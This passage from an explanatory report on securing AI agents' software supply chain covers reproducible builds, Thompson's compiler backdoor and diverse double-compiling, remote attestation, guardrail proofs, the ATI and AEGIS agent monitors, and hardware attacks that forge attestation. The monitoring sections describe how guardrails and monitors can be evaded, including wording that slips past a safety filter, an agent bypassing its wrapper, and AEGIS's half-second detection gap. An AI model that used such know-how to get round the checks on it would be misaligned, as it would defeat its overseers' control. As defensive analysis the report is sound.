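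Reliable figures for how many users verify these records are even harder to find. The attacks suggest that few do so strictly, since the records for the Red Hat packages openly showed the wrong branch. SLSA also says that few organisations can check every record for all the packages they depend on. It suggests that a trusted outside body could check the records and publish one signed summary for each package. This would save work, but users would have to trust another organisation.

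AI agents make manual checking less realistic. In Adebayo (2026), *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and up to 350 on a developer's, or almost 12 a day, not counting dependencies. Bloom sells products that block such installations, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but even a much lower number would be too many for a person to inspect. The agent program or the package installer would have to apply the rules automatically.

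If half of the most popular packages have no provenance record, an installer that requires one will reject a lot of legitimate software, and people will turn the rule off. A more practical rule is to require a record from any package that has had one before, and to ask a person when the record disappears or its repository changes. This would catch a thief who uploads directly to a project that normally publishes records, without blocking projects that have never had them.

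The final table assumes that the user has such a rule, knows which source to expect and rejects any package that fails.

| Attack | Signature from the expected signer | Record of the expected source and build system | The same record from a level 3 platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief uploads a package with a stolen publish token | Catches it, unless the thief can also sign | Catches it | Catches it |
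| Attacker uses a false package name | Catches it if the user knows the real signer | Catches it if the user knows the real repository | Catches it if the user knows the real repository |
| Attacker hijacks a genuine build | Misses it | Misses it | Blocks cache poisoning and theft of signing secrets, but misses a malicious dependency |
| Project approves a malicious change | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

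## Can outsiders check that a released program matches its source?

A provenance record is only as trustworthy as the system that built the file, because that system also produces the record. Outsiders can check a release without relying on the record by building the program themselves and seeing whether they get the same file. The Reproducible Builds project, which promotes this practice, says in its *Definitions* that a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the release bit for bit. The environment includes the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code), the libraries and their versions, and any settings that affect the result. The maker specifies all of this. Several parties then build the program on their own machines and compare hashes.

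*Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga, 2025) describes two early adopters of reproducible builds, both with unusually worried users. Bitcoin Core's developers made their builds reproducible in 2011 so that people could check that nobody had altered the program to steal their coins. The Tor Browser, which hides its users' identities, followed in 2013.

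### How a build time makes two honest builds differ

Many programs record when they were built. Suppose a toy build produces a file containing only the day of the month. The source last changed on the 1st, the maker builds it on the 2nd, and an outsider builds it on the 3rd. The table gives the first 16 digits of each SHA-256 hash.

| Where the build gets the date | Maker's file | Outsider's file | Match? |
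|---|---|---|---|
| The machine's clock | "2": d4735e3a265e16ee | "3": 4e07408562bedb8b | No |
| The last change to the source | "1": 6b86b273ff34fce1 | "1": 6b86b273ff34fce1 | Yes |

Both parties were honest in the first row, but someone who sees only the hashes can't distinguish this case from tampering. The usual remedy is the SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH setting, which holds a fixed time in seconds from the start of 1970. Build tools that support it use this time instead of the clock. Turning back the machine's clock isn't enough, according to Reproducible Builds' *SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH*, because a long build takes longer on some machines than others, so a tool that runs near the end would still record a different time.

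U-Boot's *Reproducible builds* gives a real example. U-Boot, a program that starts up many small computers, displays its build date. With the date setting at 1672531200, it shows midnight on 1 January 2023, regardless of when it was built.

### What a match rules out

If independent rebuilds match the release, nobody changed the program between the source and the release, provided that the tools all the builders used had not been tampered with. For example, an outsider who had rebuilt TanStack's packages from the recorded commit would have got files without the credential stealer, and the hashes would have differed. But the outsider would have needed to start with an empty cache, since restoring TanStack's poisoned one could have reproduced the attack. The malicious agent-framework releases would also have failed this test, because no source in Microsoft's repository could produce them.

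Rebuilding a program doesn't expose a malicious change that is in the source itself. If a maintainer accepts the change, everyone who rebuilds the program compiles it, and all the hashes match. The same happens if the build instructions specify a malicious version of a dependency.

In the 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a compression library in almost every Linux distribution, most of the malicious code was in the source repository, disguised as test files. Only the script that activated it was confined to the official release archives. Sharma, Baudry and Monperrus (2025) simplify a little when they write, in *Canonicalization for Unreproducible Builds in Java*, that the backdoor was in the archives and not in the repository, so a comparison would have exposed it. A comparison would have listed the extra script, but such archives routinely contain generated scripts that aren't in the repository,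 so someone would still have had to realise that this one didn't belong there.

### An independent verifier for Arch Linux

Drexel and colleagues set up their own server running rebuilderd, a program that rebuilds packages, to check the official packages of Arch Linux, a Linux distribution. The server checks for new packages every five minutes. Each Arch package lists the exact versions of the software present when Arch built it, so the server can install the same versions, build the source again and compare the result with the official package. If a package fails, the server retries it, waiting longer after each attempt. The researchers raised the base delay from a day to a week so that packages unlikely to ever pass wouldn't hold up new releases. The first round needed two larger machines, but a refurbished desktop computer could handle most of the work after that.

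In November 2023, the Reproducible Builds project's own tests reproduced 75.8% of Arch packages and 95.2% of those in a Debian release. Arch Linux's *Reproducible status* gives an undated count from the distribution's own rebuilder, which reproduced 12,716 packages (86.3%) and did not reproduce 2,026.

The researchers traced two of the failures to their causes:

- Sixteen packages related to Certbot, a widely used tool for obtaining website security certificates, had a faulty build script. It changed the version number partway through, after it had already used the old number to choose a dependency. Arch had therefore built the packages with a different version of that dependency from the one the finished script required.
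- fwupd, which updates the built-in software of devices, included a compressed file with the build time in its header. The researchers sent its developers a fix, which they accepted.

Neither mismatch was an attack, which is typical. Among 422 documented causes of mismatches that Drexel and colleagues cite, 30% involved timestamps, 17% involved randomness, such as files stored in a random order, and 16% involved the name of the folder where the program was built. In *rebuilderd*, the pseudonymous developer kpcyrd warns that a failed rebuild is more likely to come from an unpredictable build process than from an attack.

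A single failure to match is weak evidence of tampering. Arch's list already has 2,026 unmatched packages, so one more would attract little attention. A failure is more informative if the package has always matched before, and Debian now acts on such failures. Since May 2026, its software has kept an update out of "testing", the collection that becomes the next release, if the package used to be reproducible and no longer is (*bits from the release team*, 2026). It also keeps out new packages that Debian can't reproduce. Maintainers can request exceptions (Gevers, *Re: bits from the release team*, 2026).

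### Why many packages on npm and PyPI are hard to rebuild

Debian builds packages on its own machines and records how. npm and PyPI accept finished files from maintainers, who may have built them anywhere. An outsider trying to rebuild one of these files may not know which commit, tools or commands to use, even if the same inputs would always produce the same file. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes reproducible builds from verifiable ones, for which an outsider can also recover enough information to attempt the rebuild.

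Researchers tested the latest release of 34,005 packages from four registries. Their automated tool looked for each package's source commit, worked out its build environment, built it with the registry's standard commands and compared the result with the published file. The table shows the results for packages without a provenance record. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Registry | Rebuild completed | Completed rebuilds that matched | Matched overall |
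|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI (Python) | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

The tool most often failed to complete a rebuild because it couldn't find the right commit. Crates.io did best partly because its packages usually identify the commit. When the researchers ran their own rebuilds twice, at least 93% were byte-identical in every registry, so random variation explains little of the gap.

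These rates are low partly because the tool worked without human help, and a person who knew a project well could probably rebuild more of its packages. But the rates exclude packages with no link to a public repository, which made up between 15% and 42% of each registry.

Packages with provenance records did much better. On npm, 72.4% of the rebuilds finished and 73.2% of those matched, or about 53% overall. But most of the advantage came from the kind of project that publishes such records. When the researchers ignored the records for the same packages, the share that matched fell by at most 3.6 percentage points, and on RubyGems it rose slightly.

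To find out why rebuilds differed, the researchers examined 134 packages and identified 185 causes. The most common, accounting for 47, was a different version of a build tool or dependency. For instance, one Python package had used version 3.2.3 of a code generator, but the rebuild fetched 3.2.6. Automated jobs that edited the source before building accounted for 38, jobs that generated extra files for 28, and timestamps for only 18. Software makers could prevent many of these mismatches by recording the exact version of every tool.

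Solarin and colleagues counted packages as a match if they were identical byte for byte, or if they differed only in archive details or in a fixed list of fields that don't affect how the code runs. Sharma and colleagues warn that carelessly filtering out differences can hide a real one. For example, the install script added to Cline 2.3.0 was in a file of mostly descriptive details, so a comparison that skipped the whole file would have passed that release. Solarin and colleagues skipped only the descriptive fields, which is safer, but they acknowledge that such a match doesn't prove every ignored difference is harmless.

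### Thompson's compiler

Rebuilders can all get the same result and all be wrong if they use the same corrupted compiler. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his lecture on receiving the Turing Award, explained how to do this with the compiler for the C language. Its developers had written the compiler in C, so each version compiled the next one. Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, proceeded as follows:

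1. He changed the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password that he knew. The login program's source stayed clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source would see the trick.
2. He added code that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both changes into the new compiler.
3. He compiled this version, installed it as the official compiler and deleted both changes from the source.

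From then on, anyone who used the official compiler to compile its own clean source got another corrupted compiler, which in turn corrupted the login program. Reading the source of either program would not reveal the tampering.

Thompson gave a harmless example of how a compiler can carry information that its source no longer contains. To make a compiler recognize the symbol for a vertical tab, a programmer first has to write in the source that the symbol means character number 11. Once that version is installed, the programmer can replace the number in the source with the symbol itself. The source then no longer contains the number 11, but each later compiler still gets it from the compiler used to build it.

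*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010; first published in 2005) reports that Thompson also used the attack in practice, against another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. The corrupted compiler never left the company.

### Wheeler's answer: compile twice with a second compiler

Henry Spencer suggested a way to detect such a compiler in a short online post in 1998. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out the details and proved that the method works under stated assumptions. It needs the suspect compiler A, its published source s, and a second compiler T from somewhere else. In the simplest case, A's makers used a compiler built from s to compile s:

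1. Compile s with A and check that the result is identical to A. This confirms that the build is reproducible, but Thompson's compiler would pass too.
2. Compile s with T. The result, B, will contain different machine code from A, because T translates programs in its own way. But if s is A's true source, B should behave as A does.
3. Compile s again, this time with B, to get C.
4. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

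If c(s, X) stands for the result of compiling s with X, the test is whether

c(s, c(s, T)) = A.

The final files should be identical even when the process starts with a different compiler. Two good C compilers will turn a program that prints the result of 2 + 2 into different machine code, but both versions will print 4. Similarly, A and B are different files, but they should produce the same compiler when given s as input.

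If A contains Thompson's backdoor, it can't pass the backdoor on to C, because A doesn't run in step 2 or step 3. C is therefore clean and differs from A. If A's makers built it with an older compiler whose source differs from s, the tester compiles that older source in step 2 and s in step 3.

The method depends on several assumptions:

- T, the machines and the comparison tool must not contain anything that would interfere with this particular test. T may be slow, or even malicious in other ways.
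- T must interpret the language as s requires, including any non-standard features.
- The compiler described by s must always give the same output for the same input.
- The tester must control everything else that affects the output, such as options, libraries and embedded times.

The first assumption is the hardest to check. Wheeler recommends choosing a T with a different history, ideally one written by other people before A existed and running on a different kind of processor. An attacker would then have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways. Testers can also repeat the process with a third or fourth compiler.

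Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler in everyday use, and a small Lisp compiler with a deliberate backdoor. The method exposed the backdoor. A match doesn't show that the source is free of malicious code, however. Someone could also put a self-copying backdoor into the source for one version and remove it from the source for the next, so testers should repeat the comparison for every release and review each change to the source.

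### How much of an AI agent can outsiders rebuild?

An agent program is ordinary software, so outsiders can try to rebuild it if its source is public, as it is for Cline, OpenClaw and OpenAI's Codex in 2026. But the rebuilt program may not match the release. Cline is available through npm, where rebuilds in Solarin and colleagues' study often failed. Codex is largely compiled machine code, and packages with compiled parts matched much less often than others. Cline's audit of its npm versions shows that a useful check is possible for at least one agent, but the company did the audit itself, after the flaw had become public.

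An outsider can use the signed hashes to confirm that a copy of Claude Code is the official release, but can't check what went into it, because Anthropic doesn't publish the source.

Wheeler suggests that an organization with confidential access to a product's source could do the checking and publish the hashes. This seems workable for closed-source agents. The maker couldn't easily cheat by handing over a cleaned-up copy of the source, because that copy wouldn't compile to the released file. Users would have to trust the organization to check honestly, but they would no longer be relying on the maker's build system alone.

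For model weights, the equivalent of a rebuild is to train the model again. This rarely gives identical weights, even with the same data and program, because computers round results and the order of operations affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and the same happens when it adds the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel calculations and may combine the parts in a different order each time. Each training step builds on the last, so tiny differences grow.

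To make training repeatable, developers can force calculations to run in a fixed order, which usually slows training, and record the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data. An outsider would still need the same software versions, probably the same kind of chips, and all the training data, which most makers keep private. A second training run would also be far too expensive for the largest models. Matching weights would not rule out poisoned training data, because both runs would use it, just as a malicious change in source code would end up in both builds.

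It is more practical to check the conversion of published weights into the smaller files that many people run, because this requires no training and far less computation. If the person who converts a model names the tool, its version and the settings, others could often repeat the conversion and compare hashes. That would expose changes a volunteer made to the weights or the chat template during conversion, but not a backdoor in the maker's original.

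### Who rebuilds, and what does the installer do?

Reproducibility protects users only if someone rebuilds each release and the user's installer refuses files that don't match. Drexel and colleagues found only a few testing platforms, most of them run by the Reproducible Builds project. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) describes a system that collects results from volunteers who use Nix, a package manager with more than 80,000 packages, over 90% of them reproducible. The system has gathered more than 150,000 reports, but Malka and Engelen say the larger goal, a way to distribute software without requiring blind trust in the distributor, remains mostly unbuilt.

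Reproducible Builds' *User policies* proposes that users choose N builders they trust and install a package only if at least K of them got the same result. If three of five must agree, an attacker who had tampered with the official build would also have to corrupt three of those builders, and two could be out of service without blocking updates. This works only if the five are independent of one another. A higher K is safer but makes users wait longer for updates.

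In November 2025, kpcyrd announced repro-threshold, an experimental tool that applies this rule to apt, Debian's installer (*repro-threshold v0.1.0 released*, 2025). Running only reproducible packages isn't yet practical, according to the tool's documentation (*repro-threshold*), so users can exempt packages from the check. The rebuilders can also see which packages a user is interested in. Arch users can see the reproducibility status of their packages with a different tool, arch-repro-status (Arch Linux, *arch-repro-status 1.4.3-4*, 2026). A warning after installation may come too late, because malware can steal credentials in seconds.

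A package that matches its source on release may stop matching later, for instance if an old build tool is no longer available. In the May 2026 discussion *Grep not actually reproducible on Arch*, cen (2026) accepted kpcyrd's argument that this doesn't undo the original protection. If enough rebuilders confirmed the package when it came out, the user was right to install it. The later failure matters only to someone who wants to prove the match again, such as an auditor.

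Requiring matching rebuilds has an advantage over waiting a day before each update, because it doesn't depend on anyone discovering the attack. An installer with this rule would have blocked the malicious agent-framework releases as soon as they appeared.

But the same installer would block about three-quarters of the npm packages without provenance records in Solarin and colleagues' sample, which few people would tolerate. The researchers suggest that registries start by publishing results and warnings, then require closer matches from popular or security-sensitive packages. Coding agents and their dependencies would be good candidates for the stricter requirement.

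## Can a user check which agent is running?

Signatures and rebuilds help people who have a copy of the program, but many agents run on someone else's servers, and their users only send and receive text. A company could publish a sound agent program and run a different one. Outsiders who rebuilt the published program could confirm that it matched its source, but not that the server was running it. If an intruder had altered the program after installation, the company itself might not know that its server was running a different version.

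Asking the server for a hash of its program doesn't help, because altered software can send the hash of the original. Signed logs have the same weakness. Sokolov (2026) points out in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that a signature on an agent's log shows which key signed it, but not which program used the key. The evidence has to come from something the operator can't rewrite, which is usually the processor.

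Many server processors can run code in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area that the host should be unable to read or alter. On current servers, this is often a whole virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts. Remote attestation lets the processor send a user a signed report of the code loaded into the environment.

### How remote attestation works

1. The user's software picks a random number that it has never used before, called the challenge, and sends it to the server.
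2. The server passes the challenge to the processor. The processor already has a measurement, a hash of the code that it loaded when the protected area started.
3. The processor puts the measurement, the challenge and its firmware version into a report. It signs the report with a key that ordinary software on the machine can't read.
4. The user's software checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, confirms that the challenge is its own, and compares the measurement with a list of approved values.

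The measurement covers several pieces of software, such as the firmware, the operating system and the agent program. As each one loads, the processor calculates

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next piece),

where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Changing, skipping or reordering a piece gives a different final value, and software that loads later can't put the old value back.

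Outsiders can calculate the approved hash themselves if the program is open source and has a reproducible build, but the maker of a closed program has to supply it. Imamura (2026) notes in *Attestable Audit* that users of a closed program can then confirm only that software with that hash is running, not what it does.

The challenge prevents the operator from reusing an old report. Suppose an operator runs the genuine agent on Monday, saves a signed report and installs an altered agent on Tuesday. Monday's report still has a valid signature and an approved measurement. But on Tuesday the user sends the challenge 7391, and the saved report contains Monday's challenge, 2048. Editing the number would invalidate the signature, and a new report from the processor would contain the altered agent's measurement.

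Sokolov tested this on an emulated security chip, with a record of an agent's action tied to each report.

| What the server presented | Result |
|---|---|
| A new report from the approved setup | Accepted |
| A new report after the model's hash had changed | Rejected, because the measurement differed |
| An old report in answer to a new challenge | Rejected as out of date |
| A genuine report with a forged record of the agent's action | Rejected, because the report was tied to the original record |

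The test shows that the procedure works, but it ran on an emulated chip, so it can't show that real hardware resists attack. It also used a stand-in hash in place of a real model file.

The user also needs to know that the machine described in the report is the one answering, because an operator could produce reports on an untampered machine and answer from another. In *Kettle*, Arko and Asad (2026) describe a build system that solves this by creating an encryption key pair inside the protected area and putting a hash of the public key in the report. If the user encrypts the connection with that key, only the protected area can read what they send.

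### Proof-of-Guardrail

A guardrail is a filter that checks an agent's inputs, tool calls or answers. The developer of a chat bot can claim to use a well-known guardrail, but the bot's users can't see whether it runs. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (March 2026), Jin, Duan and colleagues proposed a way to prove that the guardrail runs, without revealing the developer's private instructions.

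The developer runs an open-source wrapper program inside the trusted execution environment. The wrapper contains the guardrail and handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The system measures the wrapper before the wrapper loads the private agent, so the measurement covers the guardrail but not the agent. For each answer, the wrapper requests a report containing a hash of the question and answer together, so the developer can't attach the report to a different answer.

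Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw agents on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolated environments. Amazon's system software provides the isolation and the signature, so the user has to trust Amazon. The agent's language model, GPT-5.1, ran on an outside service, as did Llama Guard 3, the safety model used by one of the two guardrails. The proof shows that the wrapper sent text to the service and handled the reply as its code specifies, but the user has to trust that the service ran Llama Guard.

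The checks caught every simulated attack: ten with an altered guardrail, 100 with an altered report and 100 with an altered answer. The table shows the average delays.

| Task | Ordinary server | Protected environment | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard safety check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Agent's answer in the safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Fact check with web searches | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
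| Agent's answer in the factual test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Jin and colleagues give the average increase as 34%, although the four rows average about 30%. Individual times varied so much that neither figure is precise. Producing a report took another tenth of a second, and checking it took about five thousandths. These delays are tolerable for a chat bot. The cost may matter more. The protected version needed a larger machine at $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, about 18.5 times as much, or about $138 instead of $7.50 over 30 days.

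Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising the proof as proof of safety. In their test, Llama Guard caught only 54% of unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages it flagged were safe. A malicious developer can also study the open-source guardrail and look for wording that gets past it. For example, a financial bot could give misleading advice with a valid proof attached.

The private agent might also bypass the guardrail if a flaw in the wrapper let it run commands inside. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer load only instructions, not executable code. They also recommend that users insist on guardrails that the research community considers good, since most users can't judge a guardrail themselves. That is reasonable, but the proof is then only as useful as the community's latest judgement.

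### Builds and audits that nobody has to repeat

Remote attestation can also certify work a machine has already finished. In an attestable build, a trusted execution environment compiles the program and signs a report connecting the source code to the compiled file. Users check the report instead of rebuilding the program, so the check works even if a second build would produce slightly different bytes.

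Arko and Asad summarise a 2025 design by Hugenroth and colleagues that works on AMD, Intel and Amazon systems. A small program inside the protected area records a hash of the source before the build starts. It then runs the build in an inner sandbox, hashes the result and requests a report covering both hashes. The sandbox is meant to stop the project's own code, which runs during the build, from interfering with the recording program.

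Kettle, which Arko and Asad released through their company Confidential.ai, starts a new virtual machine for each build. It writes a provenance record listing the source commit, the dependencies, the build tools and the hashes of the finished files, and puts the record's hash into the processor's report. The user's software then makes three checks:

1. The report has a valid signature from genuine hardware and the measurement of an approved Kettle release.
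2. The hash in the report matches the provenance record.
3. The hash in the provenance record matches the downloaded file.

Users of ordinary provenance have to trust whoever runs the build service, while Kettle moves that trust to AMD or Intel, the processor's firmware and the Kettle program. Outsiders can rebuild Kettle's own virtual machine image to find its approved measurement. Kettle also compares cached packages with their expected hashes, which should block a poisoned cache like the one in the TanStack attack. But like a level 3 build platform, it wouldn't stop a malicious dependency.

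Kettle doesn't yet have the inner sandbox that Arko and Asad plan to add to protect it "from the build it is observing". Until they add it, a malicious build script might be able to tamper with the record before the processor signs its hash.

Users can't learn from either kind of build whether closed source code is safe. Imamura's October 2026 proposal, Attestable Audit, also runs the inspection inside a trusted execution environment. The developer supplies the private source, the auditing program tests it, and the processor signs a report containing the source's hash and the test results. An attestable build links the same hash to the finished program. If the running server's measurement matches that program, the user knows the server is running the audited code, even though the user has never seen that code.

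This could suit an agent such as Claude Code, whose source code outsiders can't inspect. So far, Imamura has built a small demonstration that checks a Python script's syntax and runs Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes. The same design could certify a closed model's score on a safety test, though a good score wouldn't rule out a backdoor that the test never triggers.

The developer can also run many audits and publish only the favourable ones, so Imamura advises users to specify the audit themselves. Users don't have to trust the developer, but they do have to trust the chip maker, the published audit tools, and whoever physically holds the machine. Imamura recommends a host with no stake in the result, such as a cloud company.

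Arko and Asad give no timings for Kettle, and Imamura gives none for the audit. Imamura expects memory encryption and isolation to slow the work by a roughly constant factor, and each report to add a small overhead. Checking a report takes little computation in both systems because it involves only a few signature checks and hash comparisons.

### What can change after start-up?

A measurement made at start-up covers only what the machine loaded then. If an agent later reads a hostile web page and saves a false note, its program doesn't change, so a new report will show the same approved measurement. The report also stays the same if the operator of a remote MCP server changes how a tool behaves. In Proof-of-Guardrail, even the agent's instructions load after the measurement.

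Even if nothing changes after start-up, verifying what an agent is doesn't guarantee what it will do. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that a model can give different outputs for the same input.

Some systems keep measuring after start-up. Imamura describes a Linux feature that hashes files as programs open them and adds each hash to a protected record whose existing entries can't be changed. An operator could use it to hash an agent's skills and settings files, and a user could reject any agent that had loaded an unapproved one. This wouldn't work for the agent's memory, which has no approved hash.

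### Checking the setup and checking the behaviour

Two 2026 systems are designed to cover some of what start-up measurement misses. One checks an agent's parts just before the agent handles a request, and the other monitors what the agent does.

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) simulated eight organisations whose agents send each other requests. Before an agent's model runs, ATI compares the model's identity, an approved tool and a hash of the system prompt with stored values. It also checks who is asking and applies rules to each database read or write. The researchers tried 14 attacks on five models, with five wordings and three attempts for each. The table shows how often attacks were stopped, including by the model's own refusal.

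| Attack | Without ATI | With all of ATI's blocking checks |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps in a different model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone replaces a tool with a poisoned one | 79% | 100% |
| Someone alters the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Data contains hidden instructions | 51% | 52% |
| A request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |
| All 14 attacks | 43% | 84% |

Adding the check on the agent's setup raised the overall rate from 61% to 76%, a smaller contribution than the last row suggests. Checks on identity, certificates and permissions accounted for the rest. For three of the attacks, Nguyen and Husain didn't run every combination and inferred the missing results from how the checks work. For the other 11, the rate rose from 40% to 80%. Normal tasks succeeded about as often with ATI as without it, and the checks took less than a thousandth of a second per request.

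These results are only weak evidence of how well the check would work against a dishonest operator. In the simulation, each organisation checked its own agent, and the check ran in the same process as the agent. Nguyen and Husain have released a separate package that lets the receiving organisation check the caller's agent, but the results don't come from it. The package also relies on a report from the caller's own server, so a compromised server could send a false one. Remote attestation could address this, but the package doesn't include it.

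*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that monitors agents on the shared computing clusters that scientists use. Each agent gets a profile of the files, internet addresses and tools that its task requires. A monitor in the operating system records what the agent opens, sends and runs, and signs a summary every second. A central program compares each summary with the profile. If the agent breaks a rule, the system can slow it down, cut off its access to files or stop it.

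The researchers hijacked agents through poisoned data, through a temporary folder shared with other users, through a compromised tool, and by having two agents cooperate. AEGIS detected each of these four kinds of attack in all three trials, about half a second after the attack began. The delay was mostly due to the test, which started each attack halfway through a one-second interval. The central checks used less than 0.06% of the processor's time, but the monitor slowed reading by 28% in a test that only read files.

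A half-second delay in detection can be too long to prevent a theft. The agents had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes by the time AEGIS detected the attacks, and many passwords and access keys fit in 50 bytes. AEGIS therefore works better against bulk theft than against the theft of one valuable secret.

AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, but that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of one in 20. The profiles also have to be correct, since AEGIS accepts anything a profile allows. In a separate controlled test, AEGIS caught only three of the four attacks when run without an optional list of known attack patterns.

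ATI would detect a new system prompt but had no measurable effect against instructions hidden in data. AEGIS could detect an agent acting on those instructions, but probably not a substitute model that stayed within its profile. AEGIS also gives its evidence to the cluster's administrators, and its design assumes they are trustworthy, so an outside user would have to trust their account of the result.

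### TEE.fail and Battering RAM

Remote attestation depends on the processor keeping its signing key secret. Two attacks published in 2025 got around this with cheap devices called interposers, which fit between a memory module and its slot.

The attacks exploit a shortcut in how server processors encrypt memory. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the same data at the same address produces the same encrypted bytes until the key changes. Someone watching the memory can't read the data directly but can tell when a value repeats. In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues recorded the encrypted form of each entry in a table that the processor uses when it signs. They then watched which entries it read during a signature, and this revealed *k*, a secret number that the processor uses only once.

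For the type of signature involved, *k* is enough to recover the permanent private key *d*. The signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*, and *z* is a number calculated from the signed message. They satisfy

s = (z + r·d) / k,

so anyone who learns *k* can calculate

d = (s·k − z) / r,

where all the arithmetic is modulo a fixed public number.

Chuang and colleagues built their equipment for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts. They needed physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which a machine's owner already has. They extracted an Intel key from a machine that Intel's system rated "UpToDate", its fully trusted status, and could then sign false reports for programs running with no protection. They also passed off an attestation from an NVIDIA processor in another computer as their own. On AMD's newest servers, they extracted signing keys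 from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

The Battering RAM attack requires limited physical access to the server's motherboard and a device that costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack. The device makes two memory addresses lead to the same place. It does this after start-up, when the processor has finished checking for such duplicates (Keysight, 2025). The attacker can then read and change protected memory on Intel machines and falsify attestation for AMD's protected virtual machines.

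The chip makers don't plan to fix either problem on existing processors:

- Intel (2025) considers physical attacks like these outside what its memory encryption protects against, and doesn't plan to assign Battering RAM an entry in the standard public list of vulnerabilities. An integrity setting on its newer server chips gives some protection against Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the later attack.
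- AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise puts physical attacks out of scope and announces no mitigation for TEE.fail.

Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no update could change the memory encryption in current processors. A full fix needs new hardware.

The chip makers' position is reasonable for a company that rents a server from a large cloud provider and trusts its physical security. It is much less reassuring for someone who wants proof that a machine's owner is honest, because the owner can open the case. Some services have responded by checking more than the software a machine runs. They accept only processors that are in known cloud data centres or on an approved list. This makes the attacks much harder, but users must again trust the data centre's operator, a need that attestation was supposed to reduce.

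### When a firmware patch doesn't restore trust

If a flaw in a processor's firmware weakens its protection, the maker releases an update and stops vouching for the old version. Imamura calls this recovery and notes that build and audit reports signed under the old version then fail verification, so someone has to repeat the builds and audits on an updated machine. The update doesn't help if an attacker has already copied a signing key that the update leaves unchanged.

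AMD's first protected virtual machines had this weakness. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain that each chip kept the same key whatever firmware it ran. An attacker could install old firmware, use a known flaw to copy the key, and then sign reports listing any firmware version, including the patched one.

AMD's newer chips derive a different key for each firmware version from a secret inside the chip. In simplified form, firmware version *v*, from 0 to 255, gets the value

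S(v) = H applied 255 − v times to the chip's secret.

Version 10 gets the same starting value hashed 245 times, and version 11 gets it hashed 244 times. Anyone with version 11's value can hash it once more to get version 10's, but getting version 11's from version 10's would require reversing the hash function. A thief who copies version 10's value can therefore sign only as version 10 or older, and users can reject those signatures by accepting only version 11 or newer.

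This works as long as the chip's own secret is safe. Shen and Qin extracted it from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with the newer keys. They installed old firmware with a flaw AMD had disclosed in 2021, which let them run their own code on the chip's security processor. They found that AMD had protected the stored secrets against reading but not properly against writing. With the secret, an attacker can calculate the key for every version of the firmware, including versions AMD hasn't released yet.

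The attack needs full control of the server's software and firmware but no physical device, so physical security alone doesn't prevent it. Shen and Qin reported the two parts to AMD in January and April 2026. Each chip has its own secret, so compromising one doesn't expose the others. But users can't tell which Milan machines are compromised, so a cautious user would accept only those run by an operator they already trust.

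The table summarises when an update helps, assuming that users then reject reports from older firmware.

| What the attacker has | Does the update restore trust in the machine's reports? |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the flaw, but no keys | Yes |
| The key for an old firmware version | Yes, if newer versions have different keys |
| A fixed key that all versions share | No |
| The secret from which the chip derives its keys | No |
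| A key copied with an interposer, and continued access to the machine | No, because the attacker can copy the new key too |

The last case resembles the slow credential rotation at Trivy, where the intruder may have been able to access the new secrets. A label such as "UpToDate" does not show whether someone has copied the machine's key, because it reflects only the machine's firmware and settings. The chip maker can revoke the machine's certificate if it learns of the theft, but a careful thief would give it no reason to suspect one.

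### A service that checks before it sends

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, offers such checks as of 2026. According to Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, the user's device determines whether a server is acceptable instead of relying on Apple's assurance. Users don't have to request a report or know what a measurement is. The messaging app Signal has used a similar check since 2017, when it began matching users' contacts inside a trusted execution environment.

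Apple's arrangement protects users best against an intruder or a rogue employee who alters a server. It gives less protection against Apple itself, which makes the device, the software that performs the check and the servers. The check covers only the server software that handles a request, so it wouldn't reveal a malicious skill or a poisoned memory in an agent the user had set up elsewhere.
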